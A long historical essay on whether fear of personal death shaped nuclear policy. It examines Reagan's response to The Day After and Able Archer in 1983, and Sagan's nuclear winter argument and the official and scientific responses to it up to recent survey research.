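Another war game, Proud Prophet, followed in mid-1983. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, were among the lead players. The strategist Paul Bracken wrote that they followed standard crisis policies and ended up in a war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. At least as many would have died later of radiation and starvation. Bracken believes the game sobered the administration. But the government has released little of the report on it, and nobody has shown that Weinberger told Reagan the result.

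### Missile defence

On 23 March 1983, Reagan responded to American vulnerability by announcing what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by shooting missiles down. The idea had appealed to him for some time. Martin Anderson, a campaign adviser, recalled visiting the North American air defence headquarters with him in 1979 and learning that the officers there could track a single incoming missile but not stop it. According to Anderson, Reagan was dismayed that a president could only retaliate or do nothing. The National Security Archive reports that Reagan hated the thought of having to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, and that before he took office his top advisers wondered whether he would retaliate at all.

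A working shield would have protected Reagan and his family along with everyone else in the country, which a bunker could not do, and it did not require Soviet agreement, as a treaty would have. But the Soviets could reasonably fear that a country with a shield would feel free to strike first. A president's response to vulnerability may therefore come from a sincere wish to save lives and still make his rival feel less safe.

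In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, a history of the reception of *The Day After*, Overpeck (2012) draws on Reagan's memoir to suggest that the film led him to speed up this research. If so, it strengthened his commitment to a programme he had announced almost seven months before seeing the film.

### What Reagan wrote about the film

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast. In a short, matter-of-fact passage in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he wrote that the film left him depressed. He noted that it has "Lawrence Kansas wiped out in a nuclear war with Russia" and that it was powerfully done for its $7 million. He added that ABC, the broadcaster, had not yet sold any of the film's 25 advertising spots, and that he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". He ended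 with "my own reaction", which was a resolve to keep a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war.

Reagan, a former actor, judged the film as a production and wondered whom it would help politically. It clearly upset him too, but nothing in the entry suggests that he was thinking of his own death. He didn't mention his wife, his children or Washington, and the lesson he drew matched his existing policy.

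The film gave Reagan little reason to think about his own death. Overpeck reports that Brandon Stoddard, the executive who conceived it, wanted to show ordinary Americans and "not what it would be like in the President's bunker". Its victims are farmers, airmen, students and doctors. Its president survives and speaks to the other survivors by radio. In the original broadcast, an actor imitated Reagan's voice for the speech. If Reagan identified with anyone in the film, it may have been this president.

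### How the White House prepared

The Reagan administration spent the next few weeks working out how to respond. The Reagan Library's *1980s Popular Media* (2022), a guide to the archive, lists files on the film from at least seven White House offices, including five folders from the media relations office. The most revealing document is a memorandum of 3 November 1983 from Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House Office of Policy Information, to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers. Hopkins had seen the film the day before, and he urged Meese and the president to watch it "if you have not already done so". More than three weeks after Camp David, the official drafting a presidential response did not know that the president had seen the film. That would be odd if Reagan had come back from Camp David asking for new options.

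Hopkins wanted Reagan to speak on television for five minutes just before the broadcast, and he attached a draft. In it, Reagan would call the film horrifying because nuclear war is horrifying, and say that the consequences of such a war had weighed on him every day since he took office. He would blame the Soviets for the failure to agree on arms reductions and argue that a freeze would leave thousands of warheads aimed at American cities. He would also say that missile defence might some day make nuclear attacks impossible, but that the country had to keep a powerful deterrent in the meantime.

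Hopkins also attached a newspaper article for other supporters of a strong defence. He admitted that the film was terrifying, and described a scene in which a farmer carries his wife to the basement while she screams in disbelief. He wrote that anyone who had faced up to "his or her own death" would recognise her fear. So at least one person in the White House saw that the film could make viewers think of their own deaths, and he explained how to turn that fear into support for the existing policy.

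He shrewdly told conservatives not to mock the film's dialogue, attack ABC, complain of bias, deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble over how much damage it would do. A full-scale war "would end civilization as we know it", he wrote, and the film had settled whether anyone could win one. He wanted conservatives to accept all of that and argue about how to prevent such a war. He rewrote the film's plot so that an American freeze emboldened the Soviets to blockade West Berlin, which led to the same war.

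Hopkins did not get his presidential address, but his article seems to have been published, since the Reagan Library lists a *Washington Times* piece under his name from the day after the broadcast. His general approach prevailed. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) found that the administration avoided attacking the film in public, worked with private conservative groups, and succeeded in shifting the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to ways of preventing one. The administration was not wholly consistent about this, as David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave people feeling hopeless. But he too said that its real failing was not to ask how to prevent such a war.

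### Able Archer and frightened Soviet commanders

From 2 to 11 November 1983, while the White House was preparing for the broadcast, NATO held Able Archer, a command exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025) quotes a British report from March 1984, which says the 1983 exercise worried the Soviets because NATO had substantially changed its message formats and, for the first time in the series, simulated moving its forces from normal readiness to full alert.

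Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, later reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and that this "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He asked what might have happened if American forces had responded with an alert of their own. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the episode, drawing on more than 75 interviews. The board had little doubt that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought some of their forces were preparing to strike first or to hit back at an attack disguised as an exercise. In May 1984, by contrast, CIA analysts had strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict.

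Soviet leaders had some reason to fear for their lives, because the United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Herbert Meyer, a senior intelligence official, wrote on 30 November that these could hit Moscow in about ten minutes, and that some Kremlin leaders needed about that long to get out of their chairs, let alone reach their shelters. A later CIA report, published by the National Security Archive, judged that the missiles gave the Soviets an additional incentive to strike first if they thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. We don't know what individual Politburo members felt, but if fear for their lives influenced them that November, it risked making them launch sooner.

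It's unclear how much of this reached Reagan, and when. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In a 2009 interview cited by the National Security Archive (2013), he said the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that they discussed it several times. But a 1988 memorandum records him saying that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that the United States should not be swayed either way.

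Neither account fits the other papers well. News of the Soviet alarm came from British intelligence, and the American review it prompted produced no estimate until the following May, so Reagan probably knew few of the details while he was in Asia. But his diary shows more sympathy than the 1988 memorandum does. On 16 November, he wrote about setting up a direct line to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. In June 1984, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat" and that he wanted to explore this with them face to face.

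Reagan's emphasis did change, but the change concerned Soviet fear rather than his own. He had begun to think that frightened opponents were dangerous and that he ought to reassure them.

### 18 November

Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast of *The Day After*, covers both Soviet fears of attack and the film. He and George Shultz, the secretary of state, had discussed a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them, "without being in any way soft on them". He also noted that Shultz would appear on ABC straight after the film. "We know it's 'anti-nuke' propaganda," he wrote, but the administration would "take it over" and say it showed why the country must keep doing what it was doing.

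Weinberger and Vessey then briefed Reagan in the Situation Room on the complete plan for a nuclear attack, which the Joint Chiefs had worked on for two years at his request. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience." In his memoir, he wrote that the events it described resembled those in *The Day After*, and that he thought anyone at the Pentagon who still believed a nuclear war was winnable was crazy.

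Five weeks after the film depressed him, Reagan was planning to use it to defend his existing policy. Politicians often claim to be continuing a policy while quietly changing it, but he had no obvious reason to do so in his own diary. Those who believe the film converted him rarely quote the diary's sentence about propaganda.

Reagan's wish to reassure Moscow appears in the same entry, but it doesn't seem to have come from either the film or the briefing. He had written about a direct line to the Soviets two days earlier, and in February 1983 Shultz had brought the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a long private talk with Reagan. Reagan also didn't say what he found "sobering". It could have been the number of dead, the few minutes he would have to decide, or his own chances of survival.

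### The broadcast

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* on 20 November. Reagan doesn't seem to have been one of them. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day does not mention the film, though it records that he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* that afternoon. He also wrote that he missed his wife, who had left for Phoenix, and noted Israeli air raids near Beirut and a rumour that the Syrian president was dead.

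Shultz responded as the diary had predicted. He called the film a vivid portrayal of the fact that nuclear war is unacceptable, and said this had been the basis of American policy for decades. Two days later, Reagan said publicly that there was nothing new in the film. Everyone knew nuclear war would be horrible, he said, "which is why we're doing what we're doing". That week, the first Pershing missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviets walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

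### The telegram

The best-known evidence for the film's influence is a telegram that its director, Nicholas Meyer, called a myth in 2010. Reagan supposedly sent it to Meyer after signing the 1987 missile treaty, and it read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." Meyer said the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him. The Arms Control Association printed the text as fact in 2019 without giving a source, and no copy of the telegram has turned up.

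Meyer has told another story, which is better but still second-hand. In *The TV movie that terrified America*, he told McBride that Reagan's official biographer, Edmund Morris, had said the only time he saw Reagan upset was after the film, when Reagan "just went into a funk". JoBlo's *Did 1983's The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* reprints a version in which Reagan "flipped out" and went into a tailspin that ended with the treaty. But Morris did not become the official biographer until 1985, so he is unlikely to have seen Reagan's reaction in October 1983. In his published biography, Morris made the smaller but still useful claim that Reagan's diary entry about the film was the only place in his papers where Morris had found him admitting to being greatly depressed.

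The Joint Chiefs of Staff also saw the film. Meyer says a friend who attended the screening told him that they "sat there like they were turned to stone". The friend may well have been right about their reaction, but the chiefs could have sat still because they were horrified, bored or distracted.

### What ordinary viewers made of it

Surveys show how the film affected the public, though they can't show what Reagan felt. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, were less eager to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

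Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not watched. The researchers attributed this to the controversy surrounding the film. The arrival of the missiles and the collapse of the talks, both within days of the broadcast, may also have contributed, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from the film's.

Opinions about policy barely changed after *The Day After* aired. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, taken before and after it. A George Washington University poll, probably part of the same study, found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. *Time* reported another poll in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and fewer expected a war.

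The surveys suggest that a film can make people feel in greater danger without changing their minds about what would make them safer. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme interviewed. The family that favoured a freeze thought the film should shock complacent people into action, while the family that favoured deterrence called it psychological warfare meant to make Americans disarm. Reagan reacted rather like both families, in that the film shocked him but he called it propaganda and kept his opinion.

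### Did Reagan reverse course?

Reagan's tone towards Moscow changed that winter. In a speech on 16 January 1984, he stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and called for dialogue. The political scientist Beth Fischer made this shift the subject of her 1997 book, *The Reagan Reversal*. She pointed out that it came more than a year before Gorbachev took power, so he can't have caused it. She argued that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, the war-plan briefing and above all Able Archer, had made Reagan realise how easily a nuclear war could start. David Craig's 2023 book goes further in its subtitle, which GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) gives as "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War".

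Granieri accepts that Reagan's approach visibly changed but thinks his aims did not. Reagan had offered the zero option in 1981. When Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, wanted to propose only "the lowest possible number" of missiles, Reagan sided with Weinberger and insisted on zero. Weinberger said privately that no one he had ever dealt with detested nuclear weapons as much as Reagan did. Granieri thinks Reagan meant what he said about building up American forces so that he could later negotiate reductions from strength. Fischer has since significantly revised her position, in a 2015 chapter, "Building Up and Seeking Peace".

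The case for continuity also has weak points. Some of the testimony about Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons comes from interviews that former aides gave in 2002 and 2003, when they already knew the outcome. The zero option is firmer evidence because it dates from 1981, but the administration had other motives for it. Weinberger recommended it as a bold plan "to capture world opinion", and many experts thought it was designed to be refused, since it asked the Soviets to give up missiles they already had in exchange for the Americans cancelling missiles they had not yet deployed.

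Still, the diary fits Granieri's account better than the idea that the film converted Reagan. He already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons before 1983, and he still wanted a strong deterrent after he saw the film. That autumn he became interested in how frightened the Soviets were. Able Archer may have contributed to this, and so may the coming election, since a president with a reputation for recklessness had good reason to sound peaceful. We can't rule out that the film made him feel more urgency, but the only action that the surviving papers connect to it is a publicity campaign.

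### A House of Dynamite

In 2025 another film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, drew an official reply. Unlike *The Day After*, it is about the people in charge. A single missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago, American interceptors miss it, and the president has minutes to decide whether to retaliate while officials leave for a bunker. One character compares the odds of stopping the missile to a coin toss.

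The Pentagon objected to that line. In an internal memo dated 16 October 2025 and obtained by Bloomberg, the Missile Defense Agency said that its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade. Hopkins had told his colleagues in 1983 to concede the horror of nuclear war and not to argue about details, but the agency did the opposite and so invited a public argument about whether its interceptors work.

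## 1983 to 1985: Nuclear winter and the claim that an attacker would destroy itself

On 30 October 1983, three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned Americans in *Parade* that survivors of a nuclear war might freeze or starve. *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, went to more than 10 million people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan, one of the five scientists behind the nuclear winter calculations, later argued that a country that launched a large nuclear attack would destroy itself even if its victim never fired back. Unlike earlier warnings about what an enemy might do to a leader, this one concerned the effects of the leader's own weapons.

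### From burning cities to failed harvests

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from Mars, where the Mariner space probe recorded dust storms in the early 1970s. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. In 1981 a group of American scientists began to apply this finding to the dust that nuclear explosions throw up. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests might also cool the ground. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan modeled the dust and smoke together and published the results as *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. Their study is usually called TTAPS, after their initials.

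Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, in which about 10,400 warheads explode and a fifth of the explosive power falls on urban or industrial targets. The notes to Sagan's (1983) article for general readers, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, give the assumptions about fire. Fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner city, consuming 10 grams of material per square centimetre, and 1.1% of that material rises as smoke, or about 13 million tonnes. They also burn 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs, where there is less to burn per square centimetre but a larger share (3.6%) turns to smoke, adding another 124 million tonnes. Forest fires bring the total to about 225 million tonnes.

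The smoke then spreads around the hemisphere within one or two weeks. The dark soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and cools the ground below. Average light levels fall to a few per cent of normal, barely enough to keep many plants alive. In many of the large wars that the scientists simulated, land temperatures fall from a yearly average of about 13°C to between −15°C and −25°C. In the main scenario they stay below freezing for about three months and take about a year to begin returning to normal.

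Crops would fail long before temperatures fell that far. Sagan reported that a drop of 12°C to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn, even with every farm and railway intact. The 1815 eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora cooled the planet by only about 1°C, but Europe and America had killing frosts the next summer. American cities held about a week's food. Grain stores might have fed the survivors for over a year, but Sagan expected most of the grain to be out of reach once transport and civil order had collapsed.

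Nuclear tests had already released hundreds of megatons without causing a nuclear winter. The TTAPS scientists explained that the tests were spread over many years and took place over deserts, atolls and tundra, where they started no fires.

The most surprising result was that a much smaller war might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. In one scenario, 1,000 warheads with a combined yield of 100 megatons, under 1% of the world's strategic total, burned the centres of 100 cities and caused months of freezing weather. This result depended on the choice of targets and on the scientists' assumption that 3.3% of the burned material in city centres became smoke, three times the proportion in their main scenario.

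### Sagan's argument about a first strike

Sagan set out the policy consequences in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal that officials read. He estimated, very roughly, that between 500 and 2,000 warheads would trigger a climatic catastrophe. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind intended for use against each other's homelands.

He then worked out how many warheads a surprise attack would need. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had dozens of bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. To be fairly sure of destroying a target, an attacker would have to aim two or three warheads at it. A convincing first strike would therefore take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, which Sagan judged to be near the threshold or well past it. Even if the strike succeeded, the wind would carry the smoke to the attacker's own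 country in about ten days. Sagan wrote that such an attack would be national suicide "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate".

This step is less secure than it looks, because missile silos don't burn like cities. Sagan himself set a higher threshold for explosions at silos, around 2,000 to 3,000 large surface bursts, which would mainly raise dust. He relied on the fact that many bases, especially in Europe and Asia, were so close to towns or forests that attacking them would start fires there. He also thought that a 3,000-megaton attack on military targets alone might ruin American grain even if it started no fires.

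Among nuclear arguments, this is the purest form of the personal-mortality argument. Ordinary deterrence depends on the enemy's response, so a leader planning an attack can hope to destroy the enemy's missiles or frighten the survivors into surrender. Neither would protect the leader in Sagan's argument, because the attack itself would create the danger and no one on either side could stop it afterwards. The argument also comes close to isolating self-interest, because the people under the warheads would die with or without a nuclear winter, and the theory added only the danger to the attacker and to neutral countries.

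Even so, Sagan was again describing the suicide of a nation, and he knew that its leaders might fare better than its people. He noted that government leaders, and in some cases their families, had elaborate shelters, and he thought a long winter made this inequality look worse. Nuclear winter would kill mostly through hunger, and people with guards and a locked store of food would be among the last to starve. Sagan asked what good it would do to come out after six or nine months to a ruined countryside full of insect pests. That question might well discourage a leader, but it assumes that the leader would survive.

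The argument would also have had the most force with a leader who believed that a surprise attack would disarm the enemy completely, and such a leader may not have existed. Suppose a leader thinks nuclear winter would give him a 20% chance of dying if he survived the war itself. If he expects no retaliation, the theory raises his risk of dying from zero to 20%. If he already expects retaliation and puts his chance of dying in the war at 50%, it raises his risk to 60%. If he thinks there is only a one in four chance that the scientists are right, the increases shrink to 5 and 2.5 percentage points. Sagan expected 10% to 40% of the victim's silos to survive a first strike, along with most of its submarines at sea, so any well-briefed leader already had good reason to fear retaliation.

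Fear of one's own attack also doesn't lead directly to disarmament, because a leader can avoid that danger by deciding never to attack. Sagan wanted to cut arsenals by more than 90%. To justify this, he had to add that computers fail, officers disobey and leaders go mad. He argued that none of these could cause a nuclear winter if the world had few enough warheads. That is a good argument, but it concerns the danger from other people's decisions as well as one's own.

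### Safer ways to attack

Sagan saw that governments might respond by looking for ways to fight without causing a nuclear winter. They might build small, very accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding, which would destroy a silo or command post while starting few fires. He called these the perfect first-strike weapon for a world that believed TTAPS. A country might also move its missiles into cities and forests, so that attacking them would be sure to cause a nuclear winter. A small nuclear power might expand its arsenal to 500 or more warheads so that the great powers would take it seriously. Sagan thought governments would probably reject the last two ideas as too dangerous.

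The Pentagon soon received similar warnings from its own consultants. The Palomar Corporation spent a year studying the theory for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that dealt with the effects of nuclear weapons, and delivered a 73-page report in the summer of 1985. The Los Angeles Times described the report that September in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. Palomar warned that nuclear winter could make a "decapitating attack" on American or Soviet command centres more attractive, because it would take far fewer warheads than an attack on missile forces and would raise less smoke. It suggested that governments might need to build better-protected command centres.

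If they were right, an argument meant to restrain leaders by showing them that nuclear war could kill them would have made them more likely targets. Presidential Directive 59 had already given Soviet leaders reason to worry about being targeted. Killing the enemy's leaders might not prevent a nuclear winter either. Sagan pointed out that local commanders cut off from their capital might keep firing at the remaining cities for weeks, which would thicken the smoke and make it last longer.

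Palomar also found reasons for restraint. Uncertainty about the climate might reduce the temptation to strike first, and the threat of an attack by the largest Soviet missiles, which carried ten warheads each, might no longer be believable. The consultants thought smaller missiles with single warheads might be more useful than the ten-warhead MX that the Reagan administration was building. But they added that if only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, the effect might not matter much for planning, since such a war would already have destroyed almost everything.

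The theory posed a particular problem for America's allies. The Harvard Crimson argued in February 1984 that the United States could not credibly promise to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons if doing so meant certain suicide. An American leader who believed Sagan might be less likely to blunder into nuclear war, but his allies might also feel less protected from the Soviet Union.

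### Weinberger's answer to Congress

Congress ordered Weinberger to report on the theory and what it meant for policy. In his March 1985 report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke and dust from a major war could cool the Earth, but said that nobody could yet predict by how much. His scientific advisers thought the possibilities ranged from no long-term effect to months of freezing temperatures.

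Some of his technical criticisms were strong. The TTAPS model had only one dimension, height, so it left out the oceans, which hold a great deal of heat and would keep nearby land warmer. The TTAPS scientists had acknowledged this. Weinberger also cited research for the Pentagon by two analysts, Bush and Small, who had estimated what would burn in each month around each of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. They found that these wildfires would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This was a serious challenge to one part of the TTAPS calculation, but it did not apply to smoke from burning cities.

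His conclusions about policy did not depend on the scientific uncertainty he had described at length. He recalled that officials had investigated other global effects of nuclear war over the years, and had decided each time that the basic policy would be sound even if the effect proved widespread and severe. He said the same was true of nuclear winter.

Weinberger used nuclear winter as a further reason for programmes he already supported. He argued that new weapons were more accurate and less powerful, so they would start fewer fires, and that the possibility of climatic effects "adds urgency" to building them. He also argued that even a simple missile defence might reduce the effects more than any cut in weapons the Soviets were likely to accept soon. Sagan had already answered this point in *Foreign Affairs*, citing optimistic estimates that between 5% and 30% of attacking warheads would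 get through a missile defence. Five per cent of 18,000 warheads is 900, which is within the range he thought could cause a catastrophe.

Weinberger also rejected the suggestion that fear of nuclear winter would by itself deter Soviet leaders and let the United States relax a little. He replied that the country "cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope". He had good reason for caution, since nobody knew whether the Soviets believed in the effect or how the belief would influence them in a crisis. Sagan had made a related point when he wrote that a doomsday machine is useless if the other side doesn't know it is there.

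The report does not mention the survival of the president, other officials or their families, though a public document was unlikely to. Weinberger's department took the science seriously enough to fund it, raising its research budget on the subject from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. Civil defence officials, however, decided it would be impractical to change their plans until they knew more.

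Reagan had heard of the theory and, according to the National Security Archive, called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". In an interview with the *New York Times* in February 1985, a month before Weinberger's report, he recalled the lost summer after the Tambora eruption and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that. He was arguing that nobody could win a nuclear war, which he had believed for years, and he didn't mention any danger to himself.

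### What Soviet leaders believed

Three months earlier, in December 1984, American intelligence agencies had tried to find out what Soviet leaders thought. Their assessment, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), drew on scientific contacts, press reports and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. The analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear weapons policy "solely as a result" of research on nuclear winter. They thought the evidence was not yet convincing, and that Soviet leaders could see no sign of the United States changing its own forces in response. They admitted they did not know what those leaders thought in private.

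Soviet leaders had probably heard the warning. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov, and Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been chief of the General Staff. Velikhov was the main promoter of the research in Moscow and had an interest in seeming influential, but the analysts believed that the leaders had been informed. If so, they had more reason to worry than American leaders did because, the analysts noted, prevailing winds could carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than smoke from Soviet cities would reach the United States.

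The analysts also saw how badly the theory fitted Soviet military doctrine. Soviet planners emphasised massive strikes launched before the enemy could fire, which, if the hypothesis was right, "would literally be suicidal for the Soviets". The analysts predicted that Soviet officials would respond by demanding exceptionally high standards of proof, which scientists probably could not meet, rather than by giving up the doctrine. A psychologist would call this defensive processing, though the officials may have cared more about protecting a war plan than about protecting themselves from fear.

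In public, Soviet scientists presented nuclear winter as certain. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who led the work, told foreign audiences that a nuclear war of any size would either wipe out humanity or reduce it to a level lower than prehistoric. But he was using a simplified American climate model on a Soviet computer that took 40 hours to do a calculation an American machine could do in about eight minutes. He had also assumed about 700 million tonnes of smoke, compared with the 100 to 300 million that TTAPS had estimated, so his model produced a temperature drop of about 40°C over the United States. Soviet scientists privately acknowledged errors of this kind to Western colleagues, and some Soviet climate experts criticised the work.

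The CIA and its partner agencies concluded that Moscow was using nuclear winter mainly as propaganda, to persuade Western scientists and voters that America had too many weapons. Soviet media gave it more prominence abroad than at home. That is strong evidence about the publicity campaign, but Soviet leaders could have exploited the danger and also feared it. If the 1990 review of Able Archer was right, American analysts had been wrong about Soviet fear before. Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, later said the warnings had influenced him.

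The assessment's most useful idea was a way to test whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter without relying on what anyone said. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of basic survival, the period when fallout would be most dangerous. Leaders who believed in nuclear winter would have to plan for about a year, so a large increase in food stockpiles might be an early sign that the theory had begun to influence them. The analysts did not report such an increase. It would have shown that Soviet leaders believed the theory, but also that they were preparing to live through a nuclear winter.

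### Hawks, doves and influence

The historian Paul Rubinson argues that nuclear winter influenced debate in both countries. Official files contain plenty of evidence for this. Congress demanded a report, the Pentagon financed research, and a Soviet scientist testified before an American congressional subcommittee. Velikhov apparently explained to the defence minister that a nuclear war might ruin the Soviet Union whoever fired first. Neither government had discussed the subject in nearly as much detail before 1983.

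Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), reviewed the arguments of American strategists and found that most had responded to nuclear winter according to ideology. Hawks, who favoured military strength, used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons, warheads that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used the same findings to argue for arms control, global disarmament or keeping weapons only to deter an attack. A smaller group in the centre was more flexible. In *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the magazine Reason made the hawks' complaint that advocates of unilateral disarmament had "predictably" taken up the idea.

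Both accounts can be true, but only a change in leaders' positions would support the claim that fear for themselves restrained them. Rueter and Kalil give reasons to doubt that nuclear winter changed much in the Pentagon. At the end of the decade it still wanted large multiple-warhead missiles such as the MX, and they say its plans still included attacks on cities. They also list several notable books of the period on nuclear strategy and defence that did not mention nuclear winter, including Weinberger's memoir of his years as defence secretary.

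Sagan had offered an explanation for this sort of resistance before it happened. He wrote that most people put nuclear war out of their minds because they feel unable to do anything about it, and that policymakers must sometimes be tempted to do the same. Policymakers also had a professional reason, because discovering that their weapons could end civilisation by accident would reflect badly on everyone who had helped to build them. He may have been right, but the explanation is hard to test, because an official with sound scientific doubts would have behaved in much the same way.

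### The science since 1985

The dispute over TTAPS lasted for the rest of the decade, as Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) recounts. In December 1984 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found "a clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, but stressed the uncertainties. Models that included the oceans showed less cooling, and early ones gave a fall of around 10°C instead of 30°C. In 1986 two climate modellers, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, argued that the result would be more like autumn than winter. The TTAPS scientists published a milder estimate in 1990.

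Milder cooling could still cause a famine. CIA analysts noted in 1984 that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the temperature changes might damage crops significantly in some areas. Since then, researchers have focused more on food supplies than on freezing temperatures.

Paul Ingram's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023) summarises the main stages of the modern argument, which is largely about soot. In 2007 Toon, Turco and others calculated that a war between India and Pakistan could disturb the world's climate with far fewer warheads than people had thought necessary. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled a similar war and found that it probably would not. A main point of dispute is how much soot would reach the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. Observations of Canadian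 wildfires in 2017 gave Toon and Turco's group some support, because sunlight heated the smoke, which rose to 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. But those were forest fires, and it is still uncertain how much fuel a bombed city would contain and how it would burn.

In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and others published the largest recent estimate of deaths in *Nature Food*, calculating that a war using all the deployed American and Russian warheads could starve five billion people within about three years. In smaller wars, most of those who starved would live in countries that had not taken part. This makes nuclear winter a stronger moral argument than it was in 1983 and gives governments everywhere a reason to care about other countries' wars. It is less clear that nuclear winter has become a stronger personal argument to a head of government, who would be better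 placed than almost anyone else to get food.

Official reviews have not ended the dispute. Congress ordered a new study from the National Academies in its defence legislation for 2021, and it was published in 2025. The committee followed the same sequence as TTAPS, from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and found large uncertainties throughout, including how much would burn and how high the soot would rise. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a panel of scientists to examine the effects of nuclear war. Three nuclear-armed states, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, opposed it. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027.

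Scientists therefore still can't predict with confidence how cold it would get after a nuclear war. For a cautious person, a moderate chance of global famine is reason enough to avoid one, but the evidence has never been strong enough to show that attacking means certain suicide.

### Does learning about nuclear winter change people's minds?

Ingram ran an experiment on the public, though nobody has run one on heads of government. In January 2023 he recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom through an online polling company. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two graphics based on the 2022 famine study. The other half saw nothing about nuclear winter. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Ukrainian missiles hit targets deep inside Russia, and Russia responded by exploding three Hiroshima-sized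 weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Ingram asked them how they wanted their government or NATO to respond.

Few people supported nuclear retaliation, whether or not they had seen the graphics. Among the Americans, 158 of the 750 who had not seen them (21%) supported it, compared with 131 of the 750 who had (17.5%). Among the British, the numbers were 157 (21%) and 135 (18%). Ingram presents these differences as relative falls of about 16% and 13%, which sound larger than a drop of three or four percentage points.

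He also reports that the results are statistically significant, but his published counts give weaker support than that suggests. If the graphics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the American one about 8% of the time, and at least as large as the British one about 15% of the time. For the two countries combined, the figure is about 2%. The graphics probably had a small effect.

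Ingram found larger changes among supporters of the parties in power. Support for retaliation fell from 24.6% to 15.8% among people who voted for the Democrats, and from 33.3% to 22.3% among those who voted for the Conservatives. He does not discuss how the American decline was distributed: the number of Democrats in favour fell from 96 to 66, more than the whole national decline, while the number of other Americans in favour rose slightly, from 62 to 65. Comparing many subgroups tends to produce a few striking differences by chance, so this result needs to be replicated, but it would fit Rueter and Kalil's finding that people's politics influence what they think of nuclear winter.

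The design also makes it hard to say what changed people's minds. The graphics showed deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, and only the people who saw them were first asked to estimate how many people a nuclear war would kill. Some may have become more cautious simply because they had been thinking about mass death. A third group that saw only the deaths from blast and fire would have helped separate these effects.

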